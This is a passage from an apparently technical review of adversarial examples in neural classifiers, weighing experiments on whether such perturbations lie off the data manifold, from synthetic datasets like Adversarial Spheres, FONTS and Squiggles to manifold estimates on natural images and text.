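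The superposition account conflicts with the two-layer theorem on the effect of weight decay. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay and found that the final representations shrank from about 29 effective dimensions to 6, while the correlation between the attacks and the pattern predicted from interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stronger decay thus removes unused weights but also crowds the features together. The correlation measures how well interference predicts the form of an attack, not how small the attack can be, so it doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

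In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, they found that more superposition generally made the models easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They also propose that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment teach a new network something because they are made of useful features that interfere with each other. In real networks, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, showed signs of less superposition, but nobody has a way to change the superposition in such a network directly and see whether its robustness changes too.

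Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity down into a large set of features with few active at once, to count the active features in ResNet18. In its last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128, and PGD images 351, so only the PGD images were unusual by this measure. A detector tuned on PGD outliers could learn to reject anything with too many active features, but that rule would hardly distinguish an FGSM image from a clean one.

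## Experiments on synthetic data whose manifold is known

Most of these theories predict that adversarial perturbations move inputs off the data manifold. Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies, so researchers have tested this on datasets built with a generator, a program that turns a list of numbers (the *latent code*) into an input. For a printed letter, the code might hold its position, size and rotation. The manifold is then the set of all inputs the generator can produce.

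With a generator, researchers can test claims about where adversarial examples lie relative to the manifold. They can search for the generator output closest to an adversarial input and measure the distance between the two. They can also attack the latent code instead of the pixels, which keeps every altered input on the manifold, and see whether the attack still works. Some generators provide the true label of each altered input, so researchers can check whether a changed answer is an error.

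### Two spheres

An early test of this kind, usually called Adversarial Spheres, seemed to refute the location claim. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish two concentric hollow spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network labelled 20 million new points without error.

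"Adversarial Spheres" trains a classifier to tell two concentric spheres apart, then attacks it with PGD. After every step, the attack rescales the point to its original length to keep it on its own sphere. The true label depends only on length, so it can't change, but the attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

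Errors can be this rare and this close because, in high dimensions, a tiny part of a sphere can lie near almost all of it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in ten million it gives about 0.23. The limit applies to any classifier, however its errors are arranged.

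Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, the set of points where Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1. It classifies both spheres perfectly if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small average out, but an attack can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis with a coefficient outside the range. When the same network was trained on 50 million points, every coefficient ended up in the range and the adversarial examples disappeared.

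This dataset is poorly suited to finding off-manifold examples, because a sphere has codimension 1. From each point, only one line leads directly off the surface, and a boundary halfway between the spheres is 0.15 away along it. An error on the manifold at a distance of 0.18 is therefore almost as close. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's codimension argument concerns data with many directions off the manifold. They also objected that the spheres were under-sampled. By a rough calculation, even with 50 million training points, a new point on the inner sphere typically has no training point within about 1.2 of it.

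### Letters in a thousand fonts

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used data with a much higher codimension. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A generator uses six numbers to shift, shear, scale and rotate each letter. The images of a given letter in a given font therefore form a surface of at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so its codimension is at least 778.

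They attacked the pixels, allowing each to change by up to 0.3, and stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed. They then projected each adversarial image back onto the manifold by keeping the original letter and font and adjusting the six numbers until the generated image was as close as possible to the adversarial one.

The image on the manifold closest to the perturbed image was almost always the original. If the perturbation had partly rotated the letter, a slightly rotated letter would have been closer. The perturbed image's distance from the manifold was therefore almost the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

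Stutz and colleagues explain this by arguing that a well-trained network has near-zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so a small move along the manifold hardly changes the loss. The loss must therefore rise fastest perpendicular to the manifold, and gradient attacks follow that direction.

The right angle is only weak evidence for the location claim, because random noise would leave the manifold in the same way. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average less than 1% of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface. (The search also considered only the original letter and font, so an image in another font could be closer.)

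### Why errors on the manifold are generalisation errors

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the six transformation numbers directly. This produced on-manifold adversarial examples, such as a slightly rotated or sheared letter that the network misclassified, but they were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed.

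This makes sense if on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, which are mistakes on new inputs from the training distribution. Suppose a network misreads 2% of the letters that the generator produces. Its error rate on a random test set will be about 2%, and an on-manifold attack searches for letters in that same 2%. Training on more letters shrinks this set, so there are fewer errors for the attack to find. Off-manifold errors never appear in the test set, so test accuracy can improve while they remain. More clean letters also do little to correct them, just as more points on the line x₂ = 0 would never have changed w₂.

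The test error and the attack's success rate can differ, because the attack succeeds only if there is an error close to its starting point. When the attack can move in only six dimensions, a small set of errors can be far from most letters, whereas on a 499-dimensional sphere an equally small set is close to nearly every point. Gilmer and colleagues' errors can therefore be generalisation errors too, even though none appeared among 20 million test points.

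Adding on-manifold adversarial examples to the training set, with their correct labels, made the networks more accurate on clean letters, especially when there were few training images. Networks trained on pixel attacks instead needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. On-manifold examples would be bad outliers for training a detector, because they are real letters from the training distribution, which a detector should accept.

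### Curves that cross themselves

Kindermans and Staats ran a more demanding version of this comparison in 2022. Their dataset, Squiggles, contains drawings of curves, and the classifier's task is to detect whether a curve crosses itself. The generator adds 300 waves, each described by four numbers, so the latent code has 1,200 numbers. It then marks 100 points along the curve and draws them as a 60 by 60 pixel image. A geometry program computes the true label from the same points.

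The image depends only on those 100 points, which have 200 coordinates, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions even though the latent code is longer. Each image has 3,600 pixels, so the manifold's codimension is at least 3,400.

Kindermans and Staats trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-34, on 66 million images without repeating any. It labelled 98.75% of new images correctly. They then attacked it with PGD in two ways:

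- **Pixel attack.** A change to the pixels with a Euclidean length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.
- **Latent attack.** They changed the latent code instead and recomputed the true label afterwards. They tried nine sizes from 0.01875 to 4.8, and even the most effective, 0.075, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%.

The pixel attack thus lowered the network's accuracy by 86 percentage points, and the latent attack lowered it by about 4. The sizes 0.15 and 0.075 aren't comparable, because one applies to pixels and the other to the latent code, but no size of latent attack lowered accuracy nearly as much as the pixel attack. Large latent attacks were less effective than medium ones. They often changed the true label or turned the curve into one that was easier to classify.

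This is much better evidence for the location claim than the right angle in FONTS, because the same network resisted an attack confined to the manifold and failed under one that could leave it. The result could still understate the number of errors on the manifold. An attack that changes both the network's answer and the true label produces no error, so a search designed to keep the true label fixed might find more.

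#### Where the errors lie

Kindermans and Staats could recompute labels, so they could also estimate how far each curve was from the true class boundary, where a curve is just about to touch itself. They used attacks based on a network trained on a different family of curves and recorded the smallest latent change that altered the true label.

By this measure, 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. Many of these errors seem understandable because the crossing is hard to see. Errors from latent attacks also tended to be closer to the boundary than ordinary images, but not as close as errors made without an attack. Errors from pixel attacks were no closer than ordinary images, because these attacks worked on almost any image, including ones with an obvious loop.

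### Thickening the manifold with noise

If attacks succeed by leaving the manifold, they should fail once the training data covers the space around it. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training, which they compare to inflating the manifold like a balloon. Over 3,600 pixels, the noise has a typical length of 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, which is 32 times the length of the pixel attack.

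The network trained with noise scored 92.84% under the same pixel attack, up from 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful attacks.

The result fits the hypothesis, but noise both changes which inputs count as data and lets training correct weights that clean data never changes, such as w₂ in the two-weight example. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports a related effect in synthetic data that varies only slightly off the manifold. Training converged more slowly in the off-manifold directions, and the decision boundary could separate the data accurately while remaining vulnerable. Noise would speed up this convergence by increasing the variation. So the improvement shows that most of the weakness was in directions that the clean data left unconstrained, but it doesn't show that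 an attack finds the edge of whatever data the network has seen.

The errors that remained after noise training were well inside the thickened manifold, since the noisy training data reached about 4.8 from each clean image and the attack moved images only 0.15. Their distances from the true class boundary were distributed much like those of ordinary test errors. A detector trained to treat these errors as outliers would learn to reject curves that almost touch themselves, which are unusual but still in-distribution.

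Kindermans and Staats split the perturbations against the noise-trained network into a component along the original manifold and a component off it. The perturbations now concentrated on meaningful parts of the drawing, but most of their power still came from the off-manifold component.

### Why the experiments differ

The Spheres and Squiggles datasets differ in two ways that may explain why their results seem to conflict. The spheres have 499 dimensions along the manifold and one off it, so nearly all the directions open to an attack lie along the manifold. Squiggles has at most 200 dimensions along the manifold and at least 3,400 off it. Kindermans and Staats also note that the high-dimensional spheres have no equivalent of a change too small for a person to see.

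They came close to testing codimension directly by drawing the same curves at 120 by 120 pixels, which quadruples the number of pixels without adding dimensions to the manifold. Clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training again helped, giving 96.50% accuracy against an attack of length 0.15. But to change each pixel by as much as before, an attack has to be twice as long, and accuracy against that attack was 88.52%. The larger drawings are also clearer, which probably explains some of the gain in clean accuracy but can't explain why pixel attacks became more effective.

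*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found a similar effect of resolution in image datasets built for the purpose. In one of them, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier fell about fifteenfold as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels. The larger images had 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the perturbation still rose by about 60%. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the classifiers themselves.

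The other difference is how well the network generalises. On-manifold errors were rare in Squiggles partly because the network had seen 66 million images. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, found many more on-manifold errors in a harder task. They replaced photographs from ten groups of ImageNet classes with the closest images that a generator, StyleGAN, could produce, so that every image was exactly on the generator's manifold. An ordinary network classified 74.72% of these images correctly. A pixel attack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, and a latent attack reduced it to 0.26%.

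Kindermans and Staats could check whether small latent changes keep the true label, but Lin and colleagues assumed it, so some of the errors they found may not be real. Still, a network that gets a quarter of its test images wrong should have many errors on the manifold. The network also needed different training to resist each attack. Training on pixel attacks raised accuracy under the pixel attack to 38.88%, but under the latent attack only to 7.23%. Training on latent attacks raised accuracy under the latent attack to as much as 27.53%, but left it at 0.25% or less under the pixel attack.

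In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues also found many on-manifold errors, using computer-generated images of 3D objects. For 71% of the images that a ResNet18 classified correctly, they found a nearby camera setting that made it fail. The average change was 1.83% of the settings' range. The network's test accuracy was 75%, so it too had many ordinary errors for a search to find.

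In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues used data with codimension zero, which fills its space and so has no off-manifold directions. Every coordinate was between −10 and 10 for points in one class, and between 20 and 40 for points in the other. Unless the training set was extremely large, networks with over 99% accuracy still misclassified an in-distribution point near almost every point they classified correctly. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million training points weren't enough to prevent this.

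Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the manifold. The claim that they lie off it holds best when the codimension is high and the network generalises well, because the network then makes few errors on the manifold while its behaviour in the surrounding space remains largely unconstrained.

The errors in Madan and colleagues' experiment lay near the edge of the class's data that faced the other class. Plots around them showed correctly classified points, then a continuous strip of errors, then points outside the class's range. Nothing directs an attack that searches for the other label toward the opposite edge, where the coordinates approach −10.

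### How far away the adversarial example is

Even when adversarial examples lie off the manifold, their distance from it depends heavily on the classifier. Richardson and Weiss (2020) showed this in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then drew new images from these mixtures. Because they knew the probability density of each class, they could compute the optimal classifier, which picks the class under which an image is more probable.

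In 15 datasets, they gave both classes the same small spread off the manifold. For smiling and unsmiling faces, they measured the average length of the perturbation needed to fool four classifiers:

| Classifier | Average perturbation |
|---|---|
| Optimal classifier | 3.14 |
| SVM with a flexible, curved boundary | 2.23 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The data, and therefore its support boundary, was the same in all four cases. Changes below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of around 3 were clearly visible. The neural network was highly accurate, but training it on up to a million images did not significantly improve its robustness. Someone using its adversarial examples to find the edge of the data would place that edge far closer than someone using the optimal classifier's.

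Richardson and Weiss also identified a case in which the decision boundary does follow the edge of the data. In this case, one class is very narrow in some direction and the other is spread widely around it. For example, if both classes are centred at zero in that direction, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, their densities are equal about 0.03 from the centre. That is three standard deviations of the narrow class, a sensible place to say that it ends. The optimal classifier switches labels there, so the shortest attack in that direction would end at that edge.

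Adding a small, widely spread component to each class of faces reduced the average perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces. The classes in FONTS and Squiggles have no such component. Each is a thin surface surrounded by empty space, so the data doesn't determine how close the decision boundary comes to it.

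## Measurements on natural images, where the manifold must be estimated

Photographs have no generator that defines their manifold, so researchers must estimate it before they can measure how far an adversarial photograph lies from it. Adversarial perturbations are so short that a small error in the estimate can exceed them. In most measurements since 2017, ordinary attacks move images off the manifold. Random noise does too, so adversarial images should be compared with noisy images rather than clean ones.

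### Probability under a generative model

Song and colleagues model the training images with PixelCNN and report each image's probability in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, divided by the number of pixel values. Higher numbers mean less probable images, and CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an increase of 0.01 adds about 31 bits and makes the image almost two billion times less probable. A fall in probability of several orders of magnitude, typical of their adversarial images, can therefore be a small shift on this scale.

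To turn the probabilities into a test, they ranked each new image among the training images by probability. If only 500 of 50,000 training images are at least as improbable as the new one, its p-value is about 0.01. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as expected, while adversarial images had too many low p-values. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM, and was weaker on DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

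The probability test detected random noise just as well as it detected adversarial changes. Song and colleagues changed every pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, where a higher score means lower probability, compared with 175 of the clean ones. But their ResNet classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, against 92.0% of the clean ones, while DeepFool's smaller changes cut its accuracy to 6%. Low probability is therefore not enough to make an image adversarial.

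Song and colleagues reply that the data don't require a classifier to tolerate noise. They describe a classifier that copies the ResNet on inputs below 4.5 bits and answers at random above that, which would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. The point is fair for classifiers, but it doesn't help anyone use adversarial examples to find the edge of the data. By this measure, noise moves images outside the data as clearly as an attack does, and it takes almost no computation to generate.

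They also tried moving images back to probable regions by replacing each pixel value with the one within 16 of it that PixelCNN rated most probable, then classifying the result. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 6% to 80% under DeepFool and from 0% to 78% under Carlini–Wagner. Reducing the number of colours and smoothing the image with a median filter, which involves no model of the data, gave 75% and 78%. The PixelCNN method did much better only against larger perturbations. It gave 46% under FGSM, where the simpler method gave 20%, and 46% under an iterated version of FGSM, where the simpler method gave 0%. So returning images to probable regions helps against larger perturbations, at least when the attack ignores the defence.

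Another weakness of ranking by probability is that it catches only images that are too improbable. In a 3,072-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, the densest point is the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 away from it. The centre is nothing like a typical sample, yet it would pass the test with the best possible rank. Song and colleagues ran into a version of this problem, and warn that searching too widely for a more probable image would turn every photograph into the same most probable one.

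### Nearest neighbours on EMNIST

Stutz and colleagues repeated their FONTS measurement on EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST. For each attacked image, they took the flat subspace through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours as the local manifold, then measured the distance from the adversarial image to the closest point in that subspace. This distance was about the full length of the perturbation, so the attack again seemed to leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

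As on FONTS, random noise would have given almost the same result. The subspace has at most 50 of 784 dimensions, so a random perturbation would typically move an image away from the subspace by about 97% of the perturbation's length. EMNIST also has background pixels that are always black, so any perturbation that brightens one of them, adversarial or random, takes the image outside the data distribution.

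A second set of images gives better evidence that the neighbour subspace captures some real variation. Stutz and colleagues trained a generator on each class and attacked its latent code, which produced changes such as removing the tail of an 8. The resulting images were clearly closer to the subspace than those from the pixel attacks, even though the pixel attacks usually changed the image less.

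Stutz and colleagues call their approximation crude, and curvature is one reason. Suppose the data lies on a circle of radius 1 and the nearest training point is 0.5 away. The straight line to that neighbour makes an angle of about 14° with the circle, so a small step along the circle appears to leave the manifold by a quarter of the step's length. Adversarial perturbations are short compared with the gaps between training images, so this error could be large, and nobody can check its size without knowing the true surface.

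### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Instead of estimating the surface itself, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated how many dimensions the data seems to have around a given point. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of the point. If the point is on a line, doubling r doubles F, and if it is on a flat sheet, doubling r multiplies F by four. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the value that

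r · F′(r) / F(r)

approaches as r shrinks to zero. When F grows as r to the power m, this is exactly m. In practice, Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ))

They expected adversarial images to score high because an attack can use every dimension of the ambient space, and because the neighbours of an adversarial image would come from several manifolds. But a point can score high simply because it is far enough off the manifold that its neighbours are all at similar distances. Suppose four neighbours lie along a line at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 from a point on it. The estimate is 1.69, somewhat above the true value of 1 because there are so few neighbours. If we lift the point off the line by 1, the estimate rises to 5.9, even though the neighbours still form a line. If we lift it by only 0.1, the estimate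 rises only to 1.75.

The estimate therefore depends on a point's distance from the data relative to the spacing of the data. Photographs are much further from each other than from their adversarial copies, so LID computed on pixels should differ little between the two. In a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, Ma and colleagues could not separate adversarial images from others by LID at the input or in the convolutional layers. The difference appeared in the last few layers and was clearest in the network's output, where the perturbation's effect had grown large.

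A detector that combined the LID from all layers reached an AUROC of 98.94% on the strongest attack tested on CIFAR-10, and 82.38% on a one-step gradient attack. At the output layer, noisy images scored about the same as clean ones. This is the reverse of the PixelCNN result, probably because PixelCNN measures pixels, which noise changes, while LID was measuring the network's activity, which noise hardly changes. An attack is designed to change that activity, so a high LID at the output is good evidence that an attack has worked on this network, but much weaker evidence that the image is outside the data distribution.

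Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was ineffective on adversarial images computed on a different network, which fits this reading. If an image is off the data manifold, it is off no matter which network produced it, so a measure of location should not have failed here.

The estimate is also less local than its name suggests. Ma and colleagues looked for the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 random images. With ten classes, those 100 include only about ten of each, so even a clean image's neighbours must include images from other classes. They concede that the estimate is unstable on such small samples but argue that training the detector compensates. That may be enough for detection, but it doesn't make the estimate a measurement of the manifold's dimension.

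### Perturbation lengths on and off the manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders that compress each image to a short code. The code had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They used only two classes from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They varied each number in an image's code slightly, recorded how the decoded image changed, and took the flat space spanned by these changes as the manifold's directions at that image.

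They then divided the length of each PGD perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(n/k), where n is the number of pixel values and k is the length of the code. They also ran attacks confined to the manifold's directions and measured how much larger these perturbations had to be.

| Dataset | Length ratio, random direction | Length ratio, PGD perturbation | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to an unconfined attack |
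|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Shamir and colleagues point out that only a ratio above that of random noise shows that the perturbations favour directions off the manifold. By that standard, they do so only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations pointed more towards the manifold than noise did.

Most of the last column follows from the column before it, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. Attacks along the manifold had to go roughly four to six times as far as unconfined ones, while attacks confined to the directions off it had to go only 1% to 3% further. Shamir and colleagues assume that the network is nearly linear over such short distances. For a linear function, the shortest attack follows the gradient, and confining it to some set of directions multiplies its length by the gradient's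 total length divided by the length of its part in those directions. The unconfined perturbation has the same ratio because it is parallel to the gradient, and the two columns are indeed close.

So what would an attack confined to 128 *random* directions on CIFAR-10 need? About 4.9 times the distance, compared with the 6.23 measured for the manifold. Most of the extra distance is the price of having few directions to work with. On the other two datasets, the manifold's directions were easier to exploit than random ones would have been. (The Squiggles experiment avoids this problem because attacks along its manifold did little damage at any of the sizes tried.)

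Some of the attacks along the manifold may also have failed to produce adversarial examples. One added a loop to the top of a 7 to get a 9, and another shortened a plane's wings to get a bird. Perturbations this large could have changed the true class along with the network's prediction.

The biggest difficulty is the autoencoder's error. The average CIFAR-10 photograph was 7.88 away from its reconstruction, while the adversarial perturbations were about 0.3 long, so clean photographs were about 26 times further from the estimated manifold than adversarial images were from the photographs. Any distance threshold loose enough to include the clean images would also include the adversarial ones. Shamir and colleagues used only the manifold's directions and not the distance to it. This avoids the problem if the true manifold runs parallel to the estimated one, but they had no way to verify that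 it does.

### Attacks through a generator

The main evidence against the location claim on natural images comes from Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They trained generators that take a class label along with a latent code, converted each image to its code, and ran PGD on the code instead of the pixels. If the generator's outputs lie on the data manifold, so do the resulting adversarial images. These are the accuracies that remained:

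| Dataset and training | Clean images | PGD on pixels | PGD on the latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, on pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, on latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, on pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, on latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |

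Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. The first row is weak evidence for this, since both attacks leave almost no images correctly classified, and on MNIST the order is reversed. In the second row, a model trained on pixel attacks correctly classified half of the CIFAR-10 images under pixel attacks but hardly any under latent ones, so the two attacks must cause largely different errors. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet results show the same pattern, but the figures match those Lin and colleagues reported in 2020, so they don't count as a second confirmation.

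The comparison is seriously flawed because the latent attacks have no limit on how much they change the pixels. The pixel attack on CIFAR-10 could change each value by at most 8/255. The latent attack could change each number in the code by at most 0.1, but a small change in the code can produce a large change in the image. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these images may not be close to the originals. An attack that can make larger changes will usually succeed more often, regardless of the direction in which it moves the image.

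There is also reason to doubt that the generated CIFAR-10 images were on the manifold. On-manifold training improved accuracy on clean images in FONTS, and it raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10% in Lin and colleagues' experiment. But on CIFAR-10, latent training cut clean accuracy by almost 13 percentage points, as one would expect if the generated images were distorted or some of them had the wrong label. Stutz and colleagues saw similar defects directly. On FONTS, generators that had to learn the manifold sometimes produced irregular letters that were off the true manifold, and on a dataset of faces, most of their on-manifold examples did not look very realistic.

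#### Why generators fill gaps

Some of these errors are unavoidable. Most generators draw latent codes from a single connected region and turn them into images continuously, so a small change in the code never makes the image jump. The images they can produce therefore form one connected set. Real data often comes in separate pieces, which a connected set cannot match exactly.

In the first section's example, cats lie on the segment from −1 to −0.2, dogs lie from 0.2 to 1, and there is no data in between. Suppose a continuous generator takes a single number between 0 and 1 as its latent code, with code 0 producing the cat at −1 and code 1 the dog at 1. As the code rises from 0 to 1, the output must pass through every point between −1 and 1, including 0, where there is no data. The generator can map very few codes to the gap, but it must map some there.

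In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) proved a general version for continuous generators whose codes come from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer components than the data has separate pieces, then for a suitable density cutoff, some points lie inside the generator's high-density region but outside the data's.

Random sampling would rarely produce a point in the gap, but an attack on the latent code searches for codes whose images the classifier gets wrong, and the boundary between cats and dogs has to lie in the gap. The attack would therefore tend to find the generator's mistakes, which would be reported as on-manifold adversarial examples. Using a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the gaps between classes but not the gaps within a class, such as between sevens with a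 crossbar and sevens without one.

The same weakness affects defences that replace an input with the generator's closest output before classifying it, because that output may be off the data manifold. More generally, defences built on the location claim have a poor record.

### Attacks along high-variance directions

Xiao and colleagues fixed the problem of size in their second experiment by giving both kinds of attack the same limit on Euclidean length. For each class of CIFAR-10 images, they computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and confined attacks to either the 500 directions in which the images vary most or the 500 in which they vary least, out of 3,072. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy was 92.14% on clean images, 12% under attacks in the top 500 directions, 22% under attacks in the bottom 500, and 5.27% under an attack that could use every direction.

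This is a fairer test, because both sets have the same number of directions and the same budget. If adversarial vulnerability came mainly from directions in which the data hardly varies, the bottom 500 should have been the more damaging set. They weren't, which counts against the simplest version of both boundary tilting and the leftover-weights account. It doesn't rule them out, since perturbations within those 500 directions still fooled the network on most images.

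Calling the top 500 directions "on-manifold" is questionable, though. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, so more than half of the top 500 have little variance. A flat subspace that contains a curved manifold can also contain many points off it. If the data forms a circle in a plane, both directions in the plane have high variance, but a step towards the centre of the circle leaves the data while staying in the plane. An attack in the top 500 directions can therefore combine ordinary variations in a way that no photograph does, and the experiment would count the resulting off-manifold example as on-manifold.

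The corresponding result for an adversarially trained network is hard to use. The reported accuracies are 58.74% for attacks restricted to the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% for the top 1,000, which contradicts the heading above them that the top directions did more damage. Both accuracies are also lower than the 73.22% reported for an attack free to use every direction, which should be at least as strong as either restricted attack.

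Xiao and colleagues' theory conflicts less with the location claim than their experiments do. They analyse data drawn from Gaussian distributions with no variance in some directions, and show that an ordinary attack concentrates on exactly those directions because the loss there has no upper limit. They conclude that damaging on-manifold examples exist but that ordinary attacks tend to miss them. If that's right, the output of a standard attack would still lie mostly off the manifold. The counter-evidence refutes only the stronger claim that an example must leave the manifold to fool a network.

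### Whether different networks find the same points

If adversarial examples reveal where the data ends, networks trained on the same data should have roughly the same ones. Adversarial images often transfer between networks, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that they reflect something independent of the classifier. They suggested that every network trained on a dataset lacks examples from the same low-probability regions.

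The agreement is only partial. Chen and Liu review earlier results in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* and note two findings that any explanation has to cover. Adversarial examples computed on an inaccurate network can still fool an accurate one, so the two networks need not have similar decision boundaries. Yet transfer attacks consistently succeed less often than other attacks that lack access to the target's weights.

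Chen and Liu's own explanation is close to the most favourable case for using adversarial examples as probes. They model a classifier's score as the product of two factors. One says which class the input is closer to, and the other depends on its distance d from the shape that the network has learned for the data:

(r − d) / (r + d)

This second factor is 1 on the learned shape, falls to zero at distance r and is negative beyond that, which reverses the label. Two networks that have learned the same shape will make the same off-manifold errors, even if one is bad at telling the classes apart. If the learned shape is the true manifold, the network's errors begin exactly at the support boundary with tolerance r.

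Real networks don't seem to behave as the model predicts. In the model, only an input's distance from the data matters, not its direction. Nearly all of a random perturbation points off a manifold of high codimension, so noise larger than a successful attack should also fool the network. Song and colleagues' ResNet classified most of the noisy images correctly but failed on DeepFool's smaller changes. The learned shape could differ from the data manifold in a way that explains this, but then an attack would reveal the network's inaccurate representation of the data.

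More recently, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They argue that the decision boundaries of different networks partly line up near the manifold and diverge away from it, so the off-manifold part of a perturbation transfers worst. They report better transfer when they suppress that part. However, their stand-ins for the manifold include operations as simple as resizing the image, so they may just have removed fine detail.

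Neither theory has been tested directly, because nobody has split perturbations into parts along and off a known manifold and compared how well each part transfers. The partial agreement between networks still matters for the use claim. When two networks disagree, the adversarial examples for both may well lie outside the data, but in different places. A detector tuned on one network's examples would therefore be biased toward the places where those examples lie. When the networks agree, the edge of the data may be the reason, but they may also have learned the same fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argued.

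### Text

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. Text is harder to measure because it has no equivalent of a tiny change to every pixel. An attacker has to replace whole words or characters, and there is no obvious distance between "good" and "decent". Researchers therefore usually estimate the manifold from a language model's numerical representations of the text.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained a generative model on such representations and moved each input onto the learned manifold before classifying it. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) detected adversarial text by trying to separate off-manifold inputs from normal ones. Both papers assume the location claim. As with LID, success at detecting or repairing adversarial text would support the claim only indirectly,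 because an attack is supposed to change a model's internal representations, and an unusual representation may show only that the attack worked.

For text, word frequency in the training data is one measure of location that needs no neural network. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* describes an earlier detector based on the assumption that attacks favour words that were rare in the target model's training data. This is a version of the location claim that anyone can check by counting words. But a sentence with a rare word is still ordinary English, and a detector that learned to reject rare words would also reject a good deal of legitimate writing.

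## Whether models are uncertain at adversarial inputs

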